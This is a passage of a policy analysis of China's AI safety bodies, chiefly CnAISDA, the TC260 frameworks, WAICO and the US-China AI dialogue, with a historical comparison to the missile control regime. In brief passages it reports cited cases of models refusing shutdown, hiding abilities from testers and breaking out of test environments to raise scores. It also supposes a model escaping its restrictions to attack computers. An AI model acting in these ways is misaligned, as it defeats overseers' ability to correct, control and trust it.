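The first public sign of a Chinese institute came seven months later, in June 2024. Several Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about the idea at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. The month before, governments meeting in Seoul had announced their plan for a network of institutes, which China did not sign.

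In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks it should cover. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, also wanted research on the controllability of large general-purpose models. Some observers took the decision as a sign that the leaders might support a safety institute, though they had not promised one.

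Several groups were by then competing to become China's institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. Organizations with similar aims opened in Shanghai in July and in Beijing in September, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national institute. In a speech at the UN in September, Zeng showed a slide about a Chinese research network on AI development and safety, and presented the network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. CnAISDA later used almost the same name in Chinese.

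No official announcement followed for months, and there was still none when the Network met in San Francisco in November. CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation to the summit as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, an attendee's account in a technology policy newsletter. China had sent only a vice minister to the Bletchley summit.

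### An association built for talks abroad

CnAISDA's eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising choice, because it mainly works on industrial development and has little connection to AI. It may provide administrative support, or represent industry in a group with many safety researchers.

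The organizations that opened in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 are not members of CnAISDA, as DigiChina noted at the time. However, Zeng, who heads the Beijing one, is listed among the experts on CnAISDA's website. The government brought existing institutions together and so avoided choosing one over the others.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The best-known figures are:

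- **Andrew Yao**, the Turing Award winner, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI.
- **Xue Lan**, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice foreign minister, who is not on CnAISDA's website but has been its main public champion.
- **Zeng Yi**, who has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

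The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its usual English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. But the founders have not used the English name consistently, so the word order may mean less than it seems to. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped organize the launch, put development first in its English report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), and Fu called the association a "network" in an English newspaper article.

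The Chinese and English versions of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris also differ on a more important point. The English version proposes setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes giving early warning (预警) of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Setting a threshold would require its supporters to decide in advance what level of danger is unacceptable, which a general promise of warnings would not.

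CnAISDA's relationship with the government is unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers update by Singer and his co-authors, reports that Fu and the Tsinghua institute both said the association had government support, and that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, later confirmed this publicly. None of the three said which ministry, if any, the association answers to.

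CnAISDA's purpose, to speak for China abroad, is clearer. At the launch, Xue also presented it as a way to carry out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. It does not test models itself. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do, but they did so before CnAISDA existed. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, but Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had any dedicated staff or budget.

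### Why Beijing supported it

Singer and colleagues conclude that the government's backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The association's design supports this. It has respected experts and an English website, and a government needs little more than that to join international discussions. If the government had mainly been worried about dangerous models, it would have had good reason to also give the new body testers, money and access to companies' systems.

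CnAISDA also marked a change in how China took part in AI governance. Beijing usually prefers to discuss global rules at the UN, where every country is a member. CnAISDA's founding document keeps the UN as the central forum but gives safety institutes a part in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. Beijing's willingness to support work in a smaller group that other governments had designed suggests that taking part mattered to it.

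Another plausible explanation is that China's leaders had become worried about catastrophic risks. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's experts may have influenced the leaders. The worry could also have come first and led them to approve the association. But this does not explain why they created a body with no power to investigate Chinese models.

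Another explanation is the founders' own ambition. CnAISDA gave them an official platform abroad and probably more influence at home. Yao, Xue and Zeng had all signed public statements about severe AI risks before it existed, and Singer and colleagues consider their concern genuine. But well-connected experts had been trying to create a national institute for months before anything official happened, so the founders' ambition explains who proposed CnAISDA better than why the state approved it.

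China may also simply have copied other countries. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the Paris summit. In January 2025 France and India announced networks of existing organizations, as Canada had done earlier, and CnAISDA has the same structure. Its founding document describes the purpose of safety institutes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, which closely matches the original aims of Britain's institute. But governments often copy an institution because they want to work with the countries that already have one, so imitation and a wish for a seat are hard to tell apart.

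These explanations can all be partly true. The experts may have been concerned about AI and borrowed a foreign model, while officials may have approved the project because it gave China a way into international meetings. The wish for a seat would then have influenced the officials' decision without being the reason anyone proposed an institute.

### Invitation or exclusion

Even if Beijing did want a seat, it is unclear whether inviting China or excluding it had more effect. Supporters of inclusion can argue that Bletchley introduced Chinese experts to the idea of a safety institute and gave them a reason to build one, while supporters of exclusion can argue that China organized itself only after other governments had started a network without it. CnAISDA's launch is consistent with both arguments because it came after both the invitation and the exclusion.

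The argument for exclusion cannot rest on the claim that the San Francisco meeting started the project, because rival groups were competing months earlier and Zeng had shown his slide in September. Being left out may have hurried the government's decision, or it may have delayed the decision if officials feared the embarrassment of being turned away.

The Seoul statement of May 2024 is harder to rule out as a cause. The enthusiasm at the BAAI conference came only a month later, so news of a network without China could have prompted it. But several of the experts had been in contact with foreign colleagues since Bletchley or earlier, and could have reached the same idea even if China had not been excluded. Records of when officials first discussed an institute, and what they thought it would achieve, would help settle this.

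India announced an institute without being one of the Network's ten members, so a country does not need a seat, or a promise of one, to create such a body. But if India also hoped to join, its case is as ambiguous as China's.

At the Paris summit, some Chinese participants described the Network as an American attempt to standardize testing among Western countries and create de facto rules without China, according to Geopolitechs. They worried that China might respond by building a separate system. Exclusion could therefore either make China more eager to join or encourage it to organize elsewhere.

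No one had told Beijing that it would get a seat if it created an institute. Creating CnAISDA also didn't require China to slow down any company or give foreigners access to any model. At most, the case shows that the hope of taking part can persuade China's government to support a new organization that requires little of it, and it shows very little about whether that hope could persuade Beijing to accept a burdensome limit.

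### Safety rules at home

China has nevertheless done a good deal about AI safety at home since Bletchley, mostly through organizations other than CnAISDA. The most prominent result is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes the AI safety standards under the Cyberspace Administration's direction. In October 2024 IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* named TC260 as one of the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign institutes. The other four joined CnAISDA, directly or through a parent university, but TC260 did not.

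TC260 published the first version of the framework in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch. It divided AI risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society. TC260 also wrote that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, as The Standard reports. Version 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. It also gave developers and users more than 30 practical measures, such as restoring an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

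TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, deals much more with AI agents and robots than earlier versions did. It cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real computer systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for research on commonly agreed principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

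The framework also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. A foreign government that agreed with China to "implement the framework" would be endorsing much more than tests for dangerous models.

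The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Chinese officials have sometimes removed catastrophic risks from more demanding texts. An early draft of TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks. IAPS found that when TC260 began turning this document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left those risks out.

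The planned mandatory standard on agent safety could be more important, because companies would have to follow it. Its effect will depend largely on how strict the final text is and how officials enforce it. The government's May 2026 policy on agents already says that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The same month, more than 350 people from over 200 organizations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

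The industry ministry is also developing a benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts for it in July 2026. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Weapons and loss of human control are not among these headings, though they might be among the 31 risks. The centre gave a domestic reason for the project, saying that industry needed a common testing platform to help it comply with the rules.

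The hope of a seat probably explains little of this. Version 3.0's new material mostly follows changes in the technology. Wen said the drafters paid more attention to agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The government also has security reasons to act. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes the agent standard would be the first of its kind. If so, its drafters had no foreign version to copy.

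The framework does have a diplomatic use. In Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement of the new version, TC260 linked the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson mentioned it when journalists asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 would probably have published this version when it did even if Xi had not been due to visit Washington for a summit later that month, because it has released all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week in September.

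Contact with foreigners has had a clearer effect on companies and laboratories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resemble those developers from several countries made in Seoul that May. Companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on serious risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the second time. AI Frontiers reports that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

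The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a process for managing the risks of advanced AI, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. It used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. This is strong evidence that foreign methods influence Chinese safety work, but the laboratory did not need a seat in the Network to get them.

### CnAISDA's standing in late 2026

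In September 2025, China was planning a world AI organization, and Geopolitechs predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China founded the organization, WAICO, on 16 July 2026.

Two days later CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, as well as science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao presented his team's work on automated tests for advanced models, and participants discussed how countries might recognize one another's standards. CnAISDA still described itself as China's representative in exchanges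 with foreign safety institutes.

The strongest form of the prediction was therefore wrong, at least as of that summer. No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, so it cannot easily take over this part of CnAISDA's work, which had participants from four of the Network's member countries.

Geopolitechs was closer to the truth about official policy. The principles of Framework 3.0 name WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety but do not name CnAISDA. Xinhua's announcement, which credits the framework to TC260 and several other organizations, does not mention CnAISDA either, though its members may have been among the unnamed research institutes that contributed.

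Paul Triolo, who attended the July conference in Shanghai, does not think China needs a single national institute. In the Asia Society essays by Graylin and colleagues, he describes a growing division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. CnAISDA is one part of this system. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can require other companies to hand over their models before release, or that its results automatically affect regulators' decisions.

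This limits what CnAISDA could promise in return for membership of the Network. CnAISDA's members could share methods, run joint tests and attend meetings without much difficulty, but only the government could promise that Chinese companies would let outsiders test their models before release.

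## China's own organization and its direct channel to Washington

China can also seek a say in AI rules without joining a body that other governments run. It founded WAICO in July 2026, and two months later it agreed to a regular AI dialogue with the United States. The more Beijing can get from WAICO, the dialogue, or the UN, the less a place in the safety-institute network is worth to it.

### What WAICO's members agreed to

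China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and needed almost a year to sign up members. Vladimir Putin endorsed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Besides China, the 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, and ten African and 12 Asian countries.

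The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the Chinese government's website gov.cn. This aim is broad enough to cover almost any activity connected with AI.

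RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications association of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making sure that different systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. The Russian government describes the first function more modestly, according to Interfax, as making technical standards more consistent with one another. "Harmonizing" could mean that WAICO writes a common text for all its members, whereas greater consistency might require only that they compare their existing standards and remove some of the conflicts. Neither description gives WAICO the power to impose a standard on anyone.

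Neither account explains what governing organs WAICO will have or how its members will vote, and China's influence will depend heavily on these rules. If every member has one vote, China will need to persuade many smaller countries. If decisions require consensus, any member could block a Chinese proposal, although few would want to do this often in an organization that China hosts. China is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

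### Members, ratification and a first meeting

Chinese officials now count 38 founding members. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission gave that figure on 3 November, according to Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026), and the foreign ministry repeated it six days later. The increase is plausible because, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, which would bring the total to at least 34. None of those five belongs to the G7 or the EU.

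Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* counts Iran among the 29 countries that signed on 16 July, but also reports that Iran agreed to join in August. Fudan's date is probably right.

A country is usually not bound by a treaty it has signed until it ratifies or accepts it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November, and China's foreign ministry says China was the first member to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its diplomats to notify Beijing, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

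It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it takes effect. But the article gives the same date for the Russian government resolution accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry still described WAICO as an organization in preparation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

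WAICO's members held their first meeting in Beijing in November. A Tehran Times report describes the Iranian delegates' proposals but mentions no decisions. The delegates asked for an AI ethics department, and one of them said some other members had received the idea well. The request suggests that members were still discussing the organization's basic structure. The Iranians also called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, and condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran.

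### Rule-maker, development club or show

Ukraine's foreign intelligence service thinks China wants to use WAICO to gain long-term influence through access to Chinese AI, and to establish its approach to regulation in member countries without direct political pressure (LB.ua's *Китай просуває власну модель управління ШІ* (2026)). The service has reason to distrust an organization that includes Russia, but its theory does not depend on bad intentions. A commentary in The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO can shape how people use AI around the world without formal authority.

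This could happen gradually. Suppose a health ministry in a member country adopts a free Chinese model, and China trains the officials who will check it. The officials learn Chinese test methods and base their first procurement rules on them. When an ISO committee later considers a Chinese proposal on testing medical AI, that country's experts already know the method and have a practical reason to support it. Chinese open-source models had more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, so many users would already have some experience with them.

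WAICO's members could also coordinate their positions in other bodies. Thirty-eight governments make up about a fifth of ITU's membership, enough to affect an election or a dispute over which subjects ITU should cover. They would have less power in ISO, where national standards bodies vote rather than governments.

China mostly presents WAICO as a development organization. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for countries of the Global South, Xinhua reports. When Xi announced WAICO, he also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. But these are China's own pledges, which it could keep without creating an international organization.

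Other members have their own reasons for joining. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko hopes WAICO will help Russia sell its AI products abroad, according to Interfax. Iran wants computing power, which China may find hard to supply while its own companies are short of advanced chips. Members might therefore accept Chinese training and software but pay little attention to Chinese rules, or send only junior officials to WAICO's meetings if the benefits are small.

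The commentary in The Business Times says the West is tempted to dismiss WAICO as theatre, though it names no one who has done so. That view has some support, since WAICO has a very broad purpose and includes none of the G7 countries, and Beijing has gained favourable publicity from each step in creating it. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites ratification in under four months as a sign that China takes the problem seriously, but China gave up very little by ratifying a treaty it had itself proposed.

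WAICO's members have a real complaint, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the organization entirely. Economic Daily points out that developing countries have little representation in AI governance, and only one of the Network's ten members, Kenya, is in Africa. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

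WAICO could easily start by offering training and later begin setting rules. China was still setting it up in November, so it has no work to judge yet. It will be easier to assess when members have to choose between a WAICO recommendation and an ISO standard, or when China asks them to support one of its drafts. For now, WAICO gives Beijing a group of governments willing to discuss AI under its leadership, but it does not give Chinese companies a standard that European or American customers will accept.

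### An invitation to Washington

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, invited Washington to join WAICO. He wrote in the *People's Daily* that China welcomed other countries, including the United States, and that the two leading AI powers could compete and still cooperate. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* relays this from a South China Morning Post report.

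The usual question is whether the West should offer China a seat, but here the ambassador invited the United States to join China's organization. The ambassador asked for nothing in return, so the invitation was not an inducement. Beijing gave up nothing by making it, and it is diplomatically useful even if Washington never replies, because China can point out that it invited the United States while the safety-institute network has not admitted China. According to Tehran Times, WAICO's agreement opens participation to countries regardless of their political system or values.

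If the United States joined, American officials could see Chinese proposals early, argue against them in front of the countries most likely to adopt them, and offer alternatives. But they would also add to the authority of an organization that China founded and hosts, and sit with delegates who used its first meeting to condemn American military action. Trump's opposition to "globalist" AI regulation, which he repeated in Shenzhen days later, makes American membership very unlikely.

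Beijing might have doubts about the Network for much the same reasons that Washington would refuse to join WAICO. A newcomer has to accept an agenda and working methods that others chose, and its presence makes the group look more representative. Chinese officials may therefore not see an invitation as purely a favour to China.

A European government could try to bargain with the invitation, offering to send observers to WAICO or treat it as a useful partner if China committed to testing its most capable models before release. The first G7 or EU country to do so would give Beijing recognition that no current member can provide. But it would risk a dispute with Washington, which has considered making its partners choose between Pax Silica and initiatives that conflict with it. WAICO and Pax Silica do mostly different work. Ukraine's intelligence service points out that WAICO focuses on regulation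 and training, while Pax Silica is meant to protect supplies of chips and computing equipment.

### The UN and the scientific societies

The UN, Beijing's preferred forum for global AI rules, now has two AI bodies. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325. The panel assesses evidence, and governments use the dialogue to discuss how to respond.

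The panel published a preliminary report on the capabilities, risks and effects of AI in July 2026. The report's summary defines a balanced analysis as one that weighs the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Such a report could help Beijing and Washington agree on which dangers are real, but the panel consists of individual researchers, so no government has a direct say in its conclusions. The panel also does not write test procedures for laboratories to follow.

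The dialogue does include China as a government. It suits Beijing's claim that all countries should have an equal part in AI governance. WAICO's founders describe the UN as the central platform for their work, according to Klerk. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, Xinhua reports. China can thus present an organization it leads as part of the UN's effort and avoid looking like the leader of a rival bloc.

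But the UN is a poor substitute for the Network on technical subjects. Nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree quickly on how to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and no institute would want to show all of them its most sensitive methods. China's equal place at the UN gives it little influence over the few governments and companies that now test advanced models.

Chinese scientific societies founded their own body in 2026 after a dispute over sanctioned authors at NeurIPS, a leading international machine-learning conference. This is a small example of how exclusion can lead China to organize elsewhere, as some Chinese participants at the Paris summit feared it would. A scientific body can publish research and bring experts together, but it cannot make foreign safety institutes recognize a Chinese test.

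### What the channel to Washington provides

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue with a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which suggests a discussion of the most advanced future systems. According to The Express Tribune, China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That name would also cover topics such as trade in AI products and access to technology, which Beijing may want to raise.

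The incident channel could give China a quick way to tell Washington about an AI accident, which the Network does not try to provide. If a model under test at a Chinese company escaped its restrictions and began attacking computers in the United States, American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese government and consider retaliating. A prompt message from Beijing explaining what had happened, and which systems the model might attack next, could prevent a crisis and help both countries stop the damage.

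The channel will work only if the two governments agree in advance on what to report. Each will be reluctant to admit an embarrassing failure, and the company responsible may not tell its own government quickly. The receiving government also has to believe the message. A history of honest reports about minor incidents would help, but the channel may not be very reliable if the first serious case occurs before that history exists.

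The exchange of best practices for testing models before release, which Bessent listed among the aims of the talks, comes closer to the Network's work. It could mean several things:

- **Published guidance.** Officials explain documents that the other side can already read.
- **Unpublished methods.** Experts compare how they design a test and get a model to perform at its best.
- **Results.** Each government tells the other what its tests found.
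- **Joint tests.** Laboratories in both countries run the same test on the same model and look for the causes of any differences.

Bessent's phrase best fits the first two. Joint tests would be the most useful for a future agreement on limits but the hardest to arrange, because American companies have good reasons not to send the weights of their leading models to China.

The Shenzhen meetings of 18–19 November produced less on testing than on military AI. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is important if both armed forces follow it, but it does not require developers in either country to test models before release.

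China also used its position as host of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose leaders met in Shenzhen that week. Before the leaders met, Chen Xu, chair of the senior officials' meeting, said members had stressed the safe development and responsible use of AI, according to IRIB News' *توافق کشورهای عضو APEC بر استفاده ایمن از هوش مصنوعی*, which cites Reuters. China had proposed a statement on how AI and the digital economy could improve people's lives in areas like health, education and energy. Six of the Network's ten members also belong to APEC, so Beijing can talk to them about AI without waiting for an invitation. However, a general statement on responsible use is much easier to agree on than a test method.

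### What the Network can still offer

The Network's clearest remaining advantage is regular contact with European institutes, which neither WAICO, which has no EU members, nor the bilateral channel can provide. Chinese experts meet some European and Asian colleagues through CnAISDA, but those meetings depend on invitations and on who decides to attend. Membership would give Chinese experts a regular part in the Network's work.

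Contact with Asian institutes is easier to replace. China can meet officials from Singapore, South Korea and Japan through APEC or in bilateral talks. A seat in the Network would add joint technical work, which diplomats at a regional summit are unlikely to do.

The bilateral channel could give China some of the test methods that the Network's members use. American evaluators know those methods well, but they would need permission to share another member's unpublished work, and Britain or Singapore might refuse. China would also learn of the Network's guidance only after members had agreed on it, and would have no right to help write the next version.

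WAICO could develop its own test methods, and China has laboratories capable of leading the work, but getting others to accept the results would be difficult. If a Chinese company wants to reassure a German bank, a test that 38 governments endorsed in Shanghai will help less than one the bank's regulator already knows. A method written jointly with the Network's members would have a better chance of being accepted, although the members' guidance does not bind regulators.

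Recognition is harder to compare. WAICO's members recognize China as a leader, and its dialogue with Washington gives it standing as one of the two main AI powers. A government that wants to be seen as the equal of the United States may gain more prestige from a direct dialogue than from becoming the eleventh member of a technical network. Joining the Network could add acceptance by a wider group of advanced economies, including several that share American concerns about China. China cannot get that acceptance from WAICO while those countries stay out, and Washington cannot give it on their behalf.

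A seat might also last longer than the current understanding with Washington. The dialogue depends heavily on relations between two leaders whose governments are still fighting over chips, and either could suspend it after a new dispute. The Network, by contrast, has survived a change of American administration. But if relations became bad enough to end the dialogue, Washington would probably also press the other members to exclude China, so the seat would be least secure when Beijing needed it to replace the dialogue.

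## Earlier offers of club membership to China

No government has tried to trade a place in an AI body for a Chinese commitment, but in 1998 the United States similarly offered to support China's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that limits missile exports, if China stopped helping other countries build missiles. The MTCR is a fairly close match for the safety-institute network because it is small and informal, works by consensus, and began without China.

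### Promises without a seat

Seven advanced economies, including the United States, Britain and Japan, founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* counts China among the countries they wanted to deny missile technology. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to be careful about selling components and know-how. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* describes these as voluntary guidelines with no legal authority.

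China soon became an exporter itself. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan, lifted them in 1992 after China promised to follow the guidelines, and imposed new ones in August 1993, again over sales to Pakistan. China replied that the missile, the M-11, could carry 500 kilograms only 280 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit. American experts answered that it could exceed 300 kilometres with a slightly lighter load. In October 1994 China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limit, which covered the M-11, and the United States lifted the new sanctions.

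*House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* (Diamond, 1998) reports that American officials agreed in 1998 that China had sold no complete missiles since that pledge. Components and technology reportedly still went to Iran and Pakistan. Sanctions relief had therefore secured a partial change in China's conduct before anyone made China a detailed offer of membership.

### The offer China refused

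On 12 March 1998 Gary Samore, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the White House's National Security Council, set out a larger deal in a secret memo. The Washington Times printed it on 23 March, the day American negotiators began talks in Beijing. According to Diamond (1998), in *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime*, Washington wanted China to:

- set up effective controls on missile exports, including "catch-all" rules for goods that are on no control list but could help a missile programme
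- stop exporting anything on the MTCR's list to countries outside the regime
- end all help to Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes, even for missiles below the MTCR's limits.

In return, the United States would support China's admission, sign an agreement on space cooperation and let China launch more American satellites. It would also issue a blanket waiver of the sanctions Congress had imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Under those sanctions, the president had to sign a waiver for each American satellite launched on a Chinese rocket, and Bill Clinton had signed 11 in five years.

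A 1995 agreement limited China to 11 new launches to geostationary orbit (the high orbit that most communications satellites then used) over seven years, according to *China*, a chronology written for Congress (Kan 1998). A launch could bring in $40 million to $100 million, so ten extra launches would have earned China up to $1 billion.

China refused the offer. An American official told Diamond that Beijing still found its missile trade politically useful and had long objected to suppliers' cartels like the MTCR. Beijing also complained that the United States sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to whichever countries it liked. This is an American account, but it fits what China had said about such groups for years.

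Washington had put a seat and goods in one package, so we can't tell from the refusal how Beijing ranked them, only that the two together were not enough. If the official was right about the cartels, membership may even have made the package less attractive, since China would have had to endorse a kind of group it had always condemned.

China may also have doubted that Clinton could deliver. In April newspapers reported that two American satellite makers were under investigation for helping China fix its rockets, and on 22 May the House of Representatives voted to ban exports of commercial satellites to China. The House also urged the administration not to use space cooperation as an incentive. Samore insisted that the technology on offer had no relevance to missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), but China's satellite launchers and long-range missiles came from the same family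 of rockets.

A simpler bargain worked better in the same months. In October 1997 China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Clinton agreed to activate a dormant 1985 agreement that would let American companies sell China nuclear technology. In January 1998 American intelligence overheard a Chinese state company negotiating to sell Iran a chemical used in processing uranium. Washington protested. Beijing pointed out that the chemical was on neither of the two international nuclear control lists, but gave its assurance that the sale would not take place. Diamond reads this as a sign of how much China valued the nuclear agreement, which took effect on 18 March.

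In this case, the prospect of a material benefit within weeks led China to cancel a particular sale. But cancelling one shipment of an industrial chemical required China to give up far less than the missile package would have, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the size of the request matters than that the kind of reward does.

### Adopting the rules but not joining

When Clinton visited China in June 1998, President Jiang Zemin said that China would "actively consider joining" the MTCR. Two years later the two governments made a deal that did not include membership. On 21 November 2000 China's foreign ministry declared that China had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these missiles by the MTCR's figures, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, without mentioning the MTCR.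 It also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods that Chinese companies could export only with a licence.

Less than an hour later, the State Department announced what China would get (Scoblic, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, 2000). The United States waived sanctions that its law would otherwise have required for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing satellite launch licences, which it had stopped that February, and agreed to discuss extending the 1995 launch agreement (U.S. State Department, *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy*, 2000). The department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, described the arrangement to reporters as an exchange (transcript in Disarmament Diplomacy, *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, 2000).

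Reporters wondered why China had copied much of the MTCR's policy instead of joining. Boucher said that all 32 members had to consent to any admission, and that China's new commitments would be major steps towards membership if it carried them out. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Zhang Yuanyuan, told Scoblic that Beijing saw no "rush" to join and pointed out that others had drawn up the regime without China.

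This is some evidence against the view that Beijing wants a say in the rules above all. A government that valued writing the rules very highly would have pressed for membership before adopting them. Beijing instead accepted rules it had not written in return for material benefits, and put off membership, possibly because the MTCR's basic limits were already fixed and a new member would have had little left to write. The safety institutes' methods are much less settled.

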